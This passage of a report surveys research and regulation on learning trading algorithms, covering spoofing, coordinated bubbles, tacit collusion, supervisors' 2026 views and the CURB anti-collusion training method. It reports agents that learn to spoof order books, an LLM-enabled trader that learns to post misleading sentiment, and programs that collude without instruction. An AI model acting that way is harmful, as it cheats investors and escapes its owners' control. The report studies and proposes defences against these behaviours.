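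Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) derive conditions of this kind in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*. They find that, as the example suggests, a learning market maker manipulates the order book more often when it is more tolerant of inventory risk. It does so both to bring its inventory back to its preferred level and to buy and resell at a profit. They define spoofing as the special case in which the market maker would rather its misleading orders did not trade. They also find that two learning market makers can come to coordinate their manipulation.

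Cartea's team checked the conditions against order-book data from Nasdaq and concluded that an algorithm could learn to manipulate that market. This is stronger evidence than an artificial market would provide, because the data reflect how real traders respond to the state of the book. But the data come from a period when most visible orders were presumably genuine. If misleading orders became common, other traders would have reason to ignore long queues, and the left-hand side of the condition would shrink.

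In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd, one of the creators of ABIDES, tested whether a learner would discover spoofing by itself. Byrd first trained a program to recognise the behaviour of a hand-written spoofer, then replaced the spoofer with an agent rewarded only for profit. Warlick (2024) notes that an agent with this goal may end up spoofing, and Byrd's did. Byrd then used the recognition program to adjust the agent's rewards and choices. The agent stopped spoofing and earned less, but still made a profit.

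This result is encouraging for firms that want to prevent manipulation, though the agent was trained against only one detector. A more capable learner might find a new form of manipulation that the detector does not recognise, and the training would reward it for doing so.

Traders can also mislead others through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning trader control of a language model that could post to a social media feed read by other traders. The agent learned to raise its profit by changing the sentiment of its posts, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

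All of these results depend on other traders who can be misled. However well an agent learned, it could not spoof zero-intelligence traders, because they ignore the order book and the news. A simulation can therefore show that a profit-seeking program will exploit a given reaction, but the size of the profit depends largely on how strongly the designer makes other traders react.

### Planning a bubble

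Dou, Goldstein and Ji followed their study of collusion with one in which speculators manipulate the price over several periods. Dou describes three main groups in the model. Positive-feedback investors buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only within limits. A few informed speculators may coordinate.

The speculators in the first study used what Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls reactive Q-learning. In the new study, they use "coupled" Q-learning, which adds planning, so they can anticipate how today's trades will affect later situations. Ordinary Q-learning also takes future rewards into account, but it has to discover a profitable sequence of trades by trial and error.

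This example, with invented numbers, shows why a sequence of trades can be profitable when no single trade is. An asset is worth $100, and its price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares that speculators and feedback investors together hold. Two speculators buy 2,000 shares each. In the next period, feedback investors buy 1.5 shares for every share the speculators bought, and the speculators sell to them.

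| Period | Speculators together | Feedback investors | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 4,000 | No trade | $104 |
| 2 | Sell 4,000 | Buy 6,000 | $106 |
| 3 | No trade | Sell 6,000 | $100 |

The speculators make $8,000 and the feedback investors lose $36,000. The other $28,000 goes to the arbitrageurs, who sold at $104 and $106 and bought back at $100. With more capital, the arbitrageurs would have sold more shares and kept the price closer to $100.

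The speculators profit only if feedback investors buy more than one share for every share the speculators bought. If feedback investors bought only half a share for each of those, the speculators would have to sell at $102 and would lose $8,000. Dou reports that in the simulations, likewise, the speculators settle on strategies that create and exploit bubbles when feedback trading is strong.

Coordination makes the strategy more profitable. A single speculator that bought 2,000 shares would push the price to $102, lead other traders to buy 3,000 shares, and sell at $103 for a profit of $2,000. If two did this together, each would make $4,000.

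The price path that Goldstein presents starts with genuine good news. The speculators buy until the price has risen further than the news justifies, then unwind their positions as the price falls back to the asset's new value. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein calls this unwinding a "crash-like reversal". The speculators profit from both the rise and the fall, at the expense of investors who follow the trend. They can also drive the price too low after bad news and profit in the same way. The speculators cannot communicate and are not instructed to manipulate anyone.

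Dou identifies two obstacles that make this harder than ordinary collusion. One is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is attractive at first stops being so once the bubble is large. Suppose the two speculators in the example had planned to hold their shares through period 2, when the price would have reached $110, to draw in more buyers. One of them could instead sell at $108 and make $8,000 at once, leaving the other to sell into a falling market.

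The other obstacle is weak punishment. If a speculator doesn't join in at the start, no large bubble forms, and its partners struggle to penalise it, presumably because there is no inflated price for them to bring down. The trained speculators overcome both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein says these resemble the price-trigger strategies of the first study, in which speculators traded aggressively after the price crossed a limit, but that the longer plan is harder to sustain.

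A bubble alone would not prove coordination, because even a lone speculator in the example profits from creating one. But Goldstein reports that the price path differs from both the non-collusive benchmark and the path that reactive Q-learners produce. This supports the claim that planning changes the outcome, though it is weaker evidence of punishment than a test that imposes a deviation.

The result also depends on feedback investors continuing to chase the trend after losing money. Real trend-followers might persist, particularly if new ones replace those who give up. But if they learned from their losses and their response in the example fell below one share, profit-seeking speculators would have no reason to push the price beyond the asset's value.

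### The mix of traders and objectives

A market's stability may also depend on which kinds of traders it contains. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained agents with three objectives on hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Each agent could be uninvested, half invested or fully invested, and all three objectives were variations on the same reward:

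(exposure × next return − trading cost) / recent volatility − penalty × exposure in crash periods

| Agent | Change to the reward | Most influential inputs | Hours in which the agent lost over 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational arbitrageur | Penalties for volatility and turnover | Fall from 7-day high, other assets' returns, time of day | Moderately frequent |
| Manipulator | Bonus for turnover, short planning horizon | Short-term volatility, time of day, current position | Rarest, but longest spells |
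| Herd-follower | Bonus for following recent price moves | 24-hour and 4-hour price trends, time of day | Most frequent, but brief |

The rational agents had the most volatile returns where they traded at all, but their risk-adjusted performance was the most stable. Aldridge and colleagues conclude that high volatility is a poor guide to which traders are doing harm.

The agents' behaviour also depended on the learning algorithm. The researchers trained each type of agent with deep Q-learning and with REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each action directly. Deep Q-learning learned more from the same amount of data but switched abruptly between policies during training. Agents trained with REINFORCE mostly traded less erratically, but on two of the three currencies the rational agent learned never to invest. The researchers attribute this to an overly strong volatility penalty and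 do not treat it as sensible behaviour.

Each agent trained separately on recorded prices that it could not affect, so these results describe the agents' own accounts rather than the market. If the market falls by 3 per cent in an hour, a fully invested agent loses 3 per cent and the hour counts as stress, but a half-invested agent loses 1.5 per cent and the hour doesn't count. The last column of the table may therefore reflect how much each agent had invested more than its effect on stability. The "manipulator" had nobody to mislead, and is better described as a trader that favours frequent trading.

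The data are also limited. The results come from one training run per configuration and about 1,750 hours (73 days) of trading per currency. The researchers judged how long stress lasted by looking at charts, and the manipulators' longest spells clustered around one stretch of about 50 hours. About half of the hourly records had zero volume even though prices had moved, so the researchers used the gap between each hour's highest and lowest price as a stand-in for liquidity. They present the pilot as a source of hypotheses and suggest putting all three agents into one simulated order book, which could show, for example, whether herd-followers make crashes more frequent.

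Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher (2025), in *Bimodal Dynamics of the Artificial Limit Order Book Stock Exchange*, do let their traders move the price, but the traders don't learn. All 10,000 start with the same amount of cash and the same number of shares. In each period, a trader expects the price to change by a random percentage between −15 and 15, then tries to buy if it expects a rise and to sell if it expects a fall. Nobody can borrow or sell shares they don't own. The expected price change is approximately

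(σ / 2) × price × [1 / (sellers + 1) − 1 / (buyers + 1)]

where σ is the largest change a trader can expect, here 0.15. With a price of $100, nine sellers and four buyers, the price falls by an average of 75 cents.

This market ends up in one of two regimes, where the price either fluctuates around a positive level or falls to zero and stays there. The price always falls to zero when there is little money in the market and always stays positive when there is plenty. With an amount in between, two runs with identical starting conditions can end differently. Volatility is higher while the market is between the two regimes.

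The permanent collapse to zero probably results largely from how the traders form expectations. They forecast a percentage change from the current price, so once the price is zero, every price they forecast is also zero. Traders who valued a share for its dividends would start buying well before then. Still, the experiment produces two very different outcomes without learning, manipulation or any lasting difference between traders, so anyone who sees a market of learning agents collapse should check whether it would also have collapsed with random traders.

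Market rules can also make simple traders perform well. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which zero-intelligence traders captured almost as much of the possible gains from trade as people did, but only when the rules prevented the zero-intelligence traders from trading at a loss.

### When learning traders steady the price

Learning traders can bring prices closer to an asset's value if they learn to recognise mispricing and have a reason to trade against it. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained traders in ABIDES with and without experience of bubbles. Traders without this experience behaved like momentum traders, buying as the price rose, and amplified later bubbles. Those with it behaved like value traders and tended to suppress new bubbles, sometimes preventing them.

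The direction of the effect therefore depended on the traders' experience. In the planning study, speculators exploit feedback investors. Learners trained only in calm markets could take the place of those investors, while more experienced ones would be harder to exploit. The result also gives firms a reason to include crashes in their training data. But if many firms trained on the same few crashes, their programs might learn to leave the market at the same warning signs, which would bring back the problem of the ten funds.

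Arbitrageurs face a similar choice between opposing a bubble and joining it. *The Impact of AI-Powered Trading on Financial Instability* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) models a market in which arbitrageurs can steady the price by coordinating to correct it, or destabilise it by colluding to ride the bubble and sell before it bursts. Coordination among learning traders is therefore not always harmful. A single arbitrageur that sells too early may lose money while the bubble keeps growing, so correcting the price can require several to act together.

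Agents that trade well individually don't necessarily produce a good result for the market. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), agents learned to predict returns from public signals, infer hidden demand from prices and allow for the effect of their own trades. They behaved broadly like an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked. But when many of them traded together, each agent's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. They earned less, and the market was less efficient and less liquid than it would have been with ideal traders.

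That benchmark is demanding, and agents that fall short of it haven't necessarily made the market worse than it would have been without them. The harm comes from experimentation. Firms that trained their programs in a simulator and then switched off random exploration would add less of this noise to the real market, but their programs would be slower to notice when that market had changed.

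## What has been seen in real markets, and how do law and supervisors respond?

The best-known case of suspected tacit collusion in a financial market involved human dealers. In the early 1990s, NASDAQ dealers quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) looked at 100 heavily traded stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never used 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. They quoted in quarters instead, so the spread in those stocks was at least 25 cents.

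Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco began quoting odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by almost half. Christie, Harris and Schultz later found that nearly all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had switched together. The cost of making a market cannot have halved overnight, so costs alone do not explain the old spreads.

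Besides fear of retaliation, the way brokers routed orders is another possible explanation. Many brokers sent their orders to a favoured dealer who had promised to match the best quote in the market. If market makers A and B from the earlier illustration received orders this way, A would keep its 50 trades whatever it quoted. Cutting its quote from 3 ticks to 2 would lower its profit from 150 to 100. Both quoting 3 would then be an equilibrium of the one-shot game, even without threats.

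The US Department of Justice sued 24 dealers in July 1996 and settled the case. Dealers also paid about $1 billion to settle a private lawsuit. The Department's evidence included recorded telephone calls in which traders pressured others who had broken the convention. These calls made its case much easier to bring, and there would have been no such calls if two trading programs had learned the same convention.

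### Petrol stations with pricing software

The most relevant field evidence on pricing programs comes from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and they have to report every price change to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals, to infer which stations had bought the software.

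Stations that were likely to gain from the software may have been more likely to buy it. To reduce this bias, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins did not change if one adopted but rose by 28 per cent if both did, according to the 2020 working paper. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

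This is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it does not show how. The researchers could not see the programs, which may not have used reinforcement learning, and could not force a station to cut its price to see how rivals responded. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, offer another mechanism. When one seller can reprice much faster than another, the slower one knows that a price cut will win few customers before its rival responds. Prices can then stay high because the rule for responding is built into the software, even if no program has learned to punish price cuts.

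There is no well-established case of learning programs colluding in a live financial market. Neither field study above involves trading programs, and the experiments with speculators, market makers and execution programs are all simulations. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary trading records would seldom reveal such collusion.

### How much real trading uses reinforcement learning?

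Some trading systems use reinforcement learning. JPMorgan introduced an execution program called LOXM in 2017, and Royal Bank of Canada followed with Aiden in 2020. Both determine how to carry out an order that a client or trader has already chosen to place.

Nasdaq uses reinforcement learning inside its exchange. One of its order types trades at the mid price after a short wait, which helps protect patient investors from faster traders. In September 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a version in which a learning system adjusts the wait for each stock, as often as every 30 seconds. The system sets the delay for everyone who uses the order type, but it does not choose prices or compete with other learners for profit, so it is a poor example of the collusion risk seen in the simulations.

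Firms have been more cautious about programs that decide what to trade. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

The Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the industry, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives these results for the firms that completed the full survey:

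| What firms' AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined limits | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Only about 100 firms completed it, so the last row represents about two firms. The count comes from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Fewer than one in ten firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

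These figures probably understate the use of learning in trading. An execution program that a firm trained in a simulator and then froze might not count as an AI agent. Such a program can still retaliate, as Koulouris and Campajola's sellers did after the researchers switched off learning. The survey also covers only UK-regulated firms and relies on their descriptions of their own systems.

Firms' reliance on outside suppliers is a separate reason for concern about similar programs. Suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm that relies on such assurances without understanding its program would struggle to tell a supervisor whether the program would punish a rival.

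### The agreement requirement

Cartel law in the US and the EU mainly concerns how firms came to charge high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

Article 101 of the EU treaty is somewhat broader because it covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The Court of Justice defined these in 1972 as cases where firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

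Suppose A and B buy different programs, train them separately and later find that both quote 3 ticks because each program has learned to punish undercutting. The firms have had no contact and accepted no common plan. It would be hard to find a conspiracy under US law, or the contact between firms on which EU cases normally depend. If the managers had agreed beforehand to install programs that keep spreads wide, both laws would apply, even though software carried out the agreement.

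Shared suppliers fall between these cases. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Sivachandran and Paleja present this as an example of learned collusion, but the complaint relied heavily on the claim that competing landlords gave the company confidential data. That is a more conventional theory of harm, and it would not cover programs that learn only from public prices.

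*Winning at Any Cost* (2021) shows that collusion may depend little on the contact that the law looks for. In a repeated game, two agents learned to cooperate against a third, both with a channel for explicit communication and without one, although their advantage usually disappeared after 40 to 45 episodes. Unlike the pricing and trading agents in the earlier experiments, however, these agents were given a cooperative policy to learn, so a court might see the design itself as evidence of intent.

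### Rules on manipulation and testing

Other laws govern what a trading program does, but they mostly address a different kind of harm. In US futures markets, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it. That test is hard to apply to a learning program, which has no intent in the ordinary sense, so a prosecutor would look at what the people who built or ran it knew.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. Orders can count as manipulation if they are likely to give a misleading signal about supply or demand, or to hold the price at an artificial level. The learning market makers that Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas studied could therefore break EU rules even if their owners had never thought of spoofing. In principle, the rule on artificial prices might also cover some learned collusion, but an authority would first have to show what the natural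 price was.

| Conduct | Cartel law | Market-abuse law |
|---|---|---|
| Firms agree to use programs that keep spreads wide | Prohibited | Possibly relevant |
| Competitors pool confidential data through a supplier | May be illegal | Depends on the data and the trades |
| Separate programs learn to punish undercutting | Probably legal without contact between firms | Uncertain |
| Programs keep spreads wide by mistake | Legal | Probably legal |
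| A program learns to place misleading orders | Usually irrelevant | EU: likely prohibited; US: depends on intent |

EU rules also require firms to test their trading algorithms, set limits on orders and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. US brokers that give clients access to an exchange must also have risk controls. These requirements target errors and disorderly trading. If A always quotes 3 ticks and B does the same, neither breaches a limit on price, volume or message traffic. Testing A alone would also miss the collusion, because the punishment appears only when a rival undercuts it.

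### Should liability go further?

The argument for extending liability starts with the harm to investors, who pay the same 3 ticks whether the dealers agreed to collude or their programs learned to retaliate. If only the agreement is illegal, firms have a reason to let software produce the same result.

Harrington also argues that courts look for communication partly because nobody can observe the strategies in managers' heads. A program's strategy can be tested by feeding it a rival's price cut and recording the response. Harrington therefore proposes that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms themselves, whether or not their owners have communicated.

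The classic objection to banning tacit collusion comes from the legal scholar Donald Turner, who argued in 1962 that a firm with few competitors cannot help considering how they will react, so a court could hardly order it to stop. This objection is weaker for a pricing program, because its owner can remove its memory of rivals' quotes, lower its discount factor or retrain it, and an order to do any of these would be clear enough to follow. Such an order might not help, however, since Dou, Goldstein and Ji warn that limiting memory could make over-pruning worse.

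A more serious objection is that the law might punish competitive behaviour. A market maker may widen its spread because clients know more than it does, or match a rival's lower quote because the market has become less risky. If the law treats such behaviour as suspect, some firms may quote less often or leave, and investors would pay more. The regret-based audits described earlier avoid questions of intent, but they can pass a colluding market maker if the auditor allows for a high enough cost of risk.

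It is also unclear who should be liable. In the example, A's program deters B from undercutting and B's deters A, possibly without either owner knowing. Strict liability would make both firms test for this in advance, but it would also hold each firm responsible for a pattern that depended on the other's program, which it had never seen. A narrower rule would make a firm liable only if it kept using a program after learning that it punishes undercutting. That would be fairer, but it would give firms a reason not to test their programs.

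In a 2024 speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that a manager who chooses a complex trading engine over a simpler one is responsible for any problem caused by the difference between them. On this strict view, a manager could not escape responsibility by saying that nobody told the program to do what it did. Hall was speaking personally and about harmful conduct that already breaks the rules, so his view would not by itself make tacit collusion illegal.

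### What supervisors said in 2026

In a letter published in April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was already using simulations to study herding, including Project Logos, the joint work on language-model portfolio managers described earlier.

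Breeden's speech in June focused on the same danger. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or the public want. Breeden argued that supervisors must therefore ask not only whether each firm uses its own model well, but also whether the financial system can observe and contain the models' combined behaviour.

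She also doubted whether existing rules, which apply to all technologies alike, would remain sufficient, because they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and a human cannot realistically approve everything an agent does. 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘* reports that, in answers after the speech, she insisted that a person must still be responsible for the model. A manager can be accountable for a program without approving each order, so the two positions are compatible, but they leave open what the manager would have to check.

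The speech does not mention collusion, but Hall did in November, in a talk called "Principals and Agents". He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, he had told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

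The full Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, published its view on 26 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and interactions between them. Its summary connects this mainly with cyber and operational risk. According to Business Quarter, the committee thought that agents had so far seen limited use in systemically important functions, and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also recognised that markets could be harmed even if every agent did what its owner intended.

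That last point is difficult for the international guidance to address. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, proposed 12 "sound practices" for AI on 10 June and invited comments until 22 July. It strongly encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The practices cover areas including board oversight, model selection, data, explainability and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). XBRL's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026) notes that they extend to AI agents.

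All of this would help a firm understand its own program, but two well-governed firms could still own programs that collude or sell at the same moment. To detect this, someone would have to test several firms' programs together, and competitors have good reasons not to show one another their code. A supervisor could run such a test, though it would need access to the programs and a realistic market to run them in.

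### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Breeden suggested that Project Logos could examine whether markets need new guardrails to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. These would be similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, or kill switches, which disconnect a program or cancel its orders.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is some evidence that trading pauses help. As the E-Mini future fell sharply, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems halted trading in it for five seconds, which is a long time for programs that are reacting to each other. The joint report by the two US market regulators found that the price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one episode cannot show what would have happened without it.

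In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed it for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show in a model how such a rule can make a halt more likely, because traders who fear being locked in sell sooner as the price nears the limit.

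Learning traders could pick up this habit from experience. If trading always stopped at $95, ten funds might all learn to sell at $96, recreating the problem of the shared selling level. A pause works better when it gives buyers time to arrive, and is less useful when every fund will still want to sell afterwards.

The case for a kill switch at each firm is stronger than the case for a market-wide one. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. If staff had been able to disconnect it in the first minute, they would have prevented most of the loss. A market-wide switch is riskier because it would also shut off programs that were working properly, including the market makers that others needed to trade with. It would stop execution programs partway through sales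 and leave firms with unhedged positions.

Neither tool does anything about wide spreads. If A and B both quote 3 ticks, the market looks calm and nothing would trigger a halt.

### Public objectives in the reward

Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into what agents try to maximise. The closest evidence is Byrd's experiment, in which an agent trained with a spoofing detector stopped spoofing and remained profitable. It is easier to train agents to avoid spoofing than to avoid wide spreads, because a detector can be trained on examples of spoofing.

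In the illustration, a penalty of 1 tick on every trade at the wider quote would remove the gain from collusion. If both market makers quote 3, each earns 150 ticks and pays a penalty of 50, leaving the same 100 as under competition. But suppose losses to informed traders rise to 2.5 ticks per trade. Quoting 2 now loses half a tick per trade. Quoting 3 would earn half a tick without the penalty but loses half a tick with it, so both market makers would do better to stop quoting.

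To avoid this, the penalty would have to move with the competitive spread, which supervisors usually don't know. An objective such as continuing to quote during a crash has a similar problem. It would help other investors when they most needed it, but somebody would have to bear the losses.

### Training agents not to retaliate

A penalty can instead target the threat that supports collusion. In September 2026, Sivachandran and Paleja proposed a method called CURB, short for "Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection". It measures how much an agent's choices depend on whether its rival has just undercut, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

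penalty = λ × ½ × sum over actions of |probability after undercutting − probability otherwise|

If A quotes 2 whenever B has just quoted 2 and quotes 3 otherwise, B's last quote changes A's probabilities of quoting 2 and 3 by 1 each, so the penalty is λ. If A ignores B's last quote, the penalty is zero. Sivachandran and Paleja scale profits so that each agent's share of the joint maximum is 1, which corresponds to 150 ticks here. At λ = 0.5, A would lose 75 ticks per period for having a retaliatory policy, even if B never undercut. If both quoted 3, A would then be left with 75 ticks, less than the 100 it earns by competing.

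The penalty cannot deal with two agents that always quote 3 regardless of each other, since neither retaliates. The second part of the method targets this case by adding five invented experiences to each agent's learning every 100 periods. In each one, the agent undercuts and its rival does nothing. This raises the agent's estimate of what undercutting earns, which works against the kind of mistake that kept spreads wide in several of the earlier simulations.

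The researchers tested CURB in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 runs of 3 million periods for each setting:

| Training | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.88 |
| Under a platform rule that favours cheaper sellers | 0.07 |
| Under a version of that rule that also uses past prices | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 0.002 |

The researchers removed the platform rules before measuring those results to see whether the sellers had learned to compete without them. CURB's sellers settled almost exactly at the competitive price of 1.47, compared with about 1.82 under ordinary Q-learning. A penalty weight of 0.05 made little difference.

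Both parts of the method were necessary. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone only partly reduced the index, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. In a separate test, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price. An ordinary rival lowered its price too, while a rival trained with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5 did not respond.

CURB also brought the index close to zero with three sellers and in a game where firms choose quantities, both at λ = 0.5. It substantially reduced collusion between agents that used neural networks. The researchers did not test it in a financial market.

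Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two agents and a large enough penalty, no equilibrium that the method reaches can depend on punishment. Ignoring errors in recognising undercutting, the penalty weight has to exceed

(highest profit − lowest profit)² / [(1 − δ) × value lost to punishment]

For A and B at δ = 0.95, permanent punishment reduces the value of the future from 3000 to 2000. The formula gives 200² / (0.05 × 1000) = 800 ticks, or 5.3 on the scale used in the experiments, where the largest weight was 0.5. The experiments succeeded with much smaller penalties than the proof would require here, so the result depends on how these particular agents learn. The proof also allows high prices that need no punishment, and does not cover the invented experiences.

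CURB would be harder to apply to trading. It requires data on each rival's actions, whereas speculators usually see only the price. It also counts a price as undercutting if it is below the recent median, which works when demand and costs never change. In a real market, news of lower volatility could lead B to narrow its spread and A to follow a moment later. CURB would penalise A's response as retaliation, although a competitive market maker should match a better quote.

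The experiments also trained every seller with CURB, so they do not show what happens when one firm uses it and its rivals don't. They do not explain why a firm would give up profits that the law currently lets it keep. A regulator could require the method, but would then have to verify how each firm trained its program.
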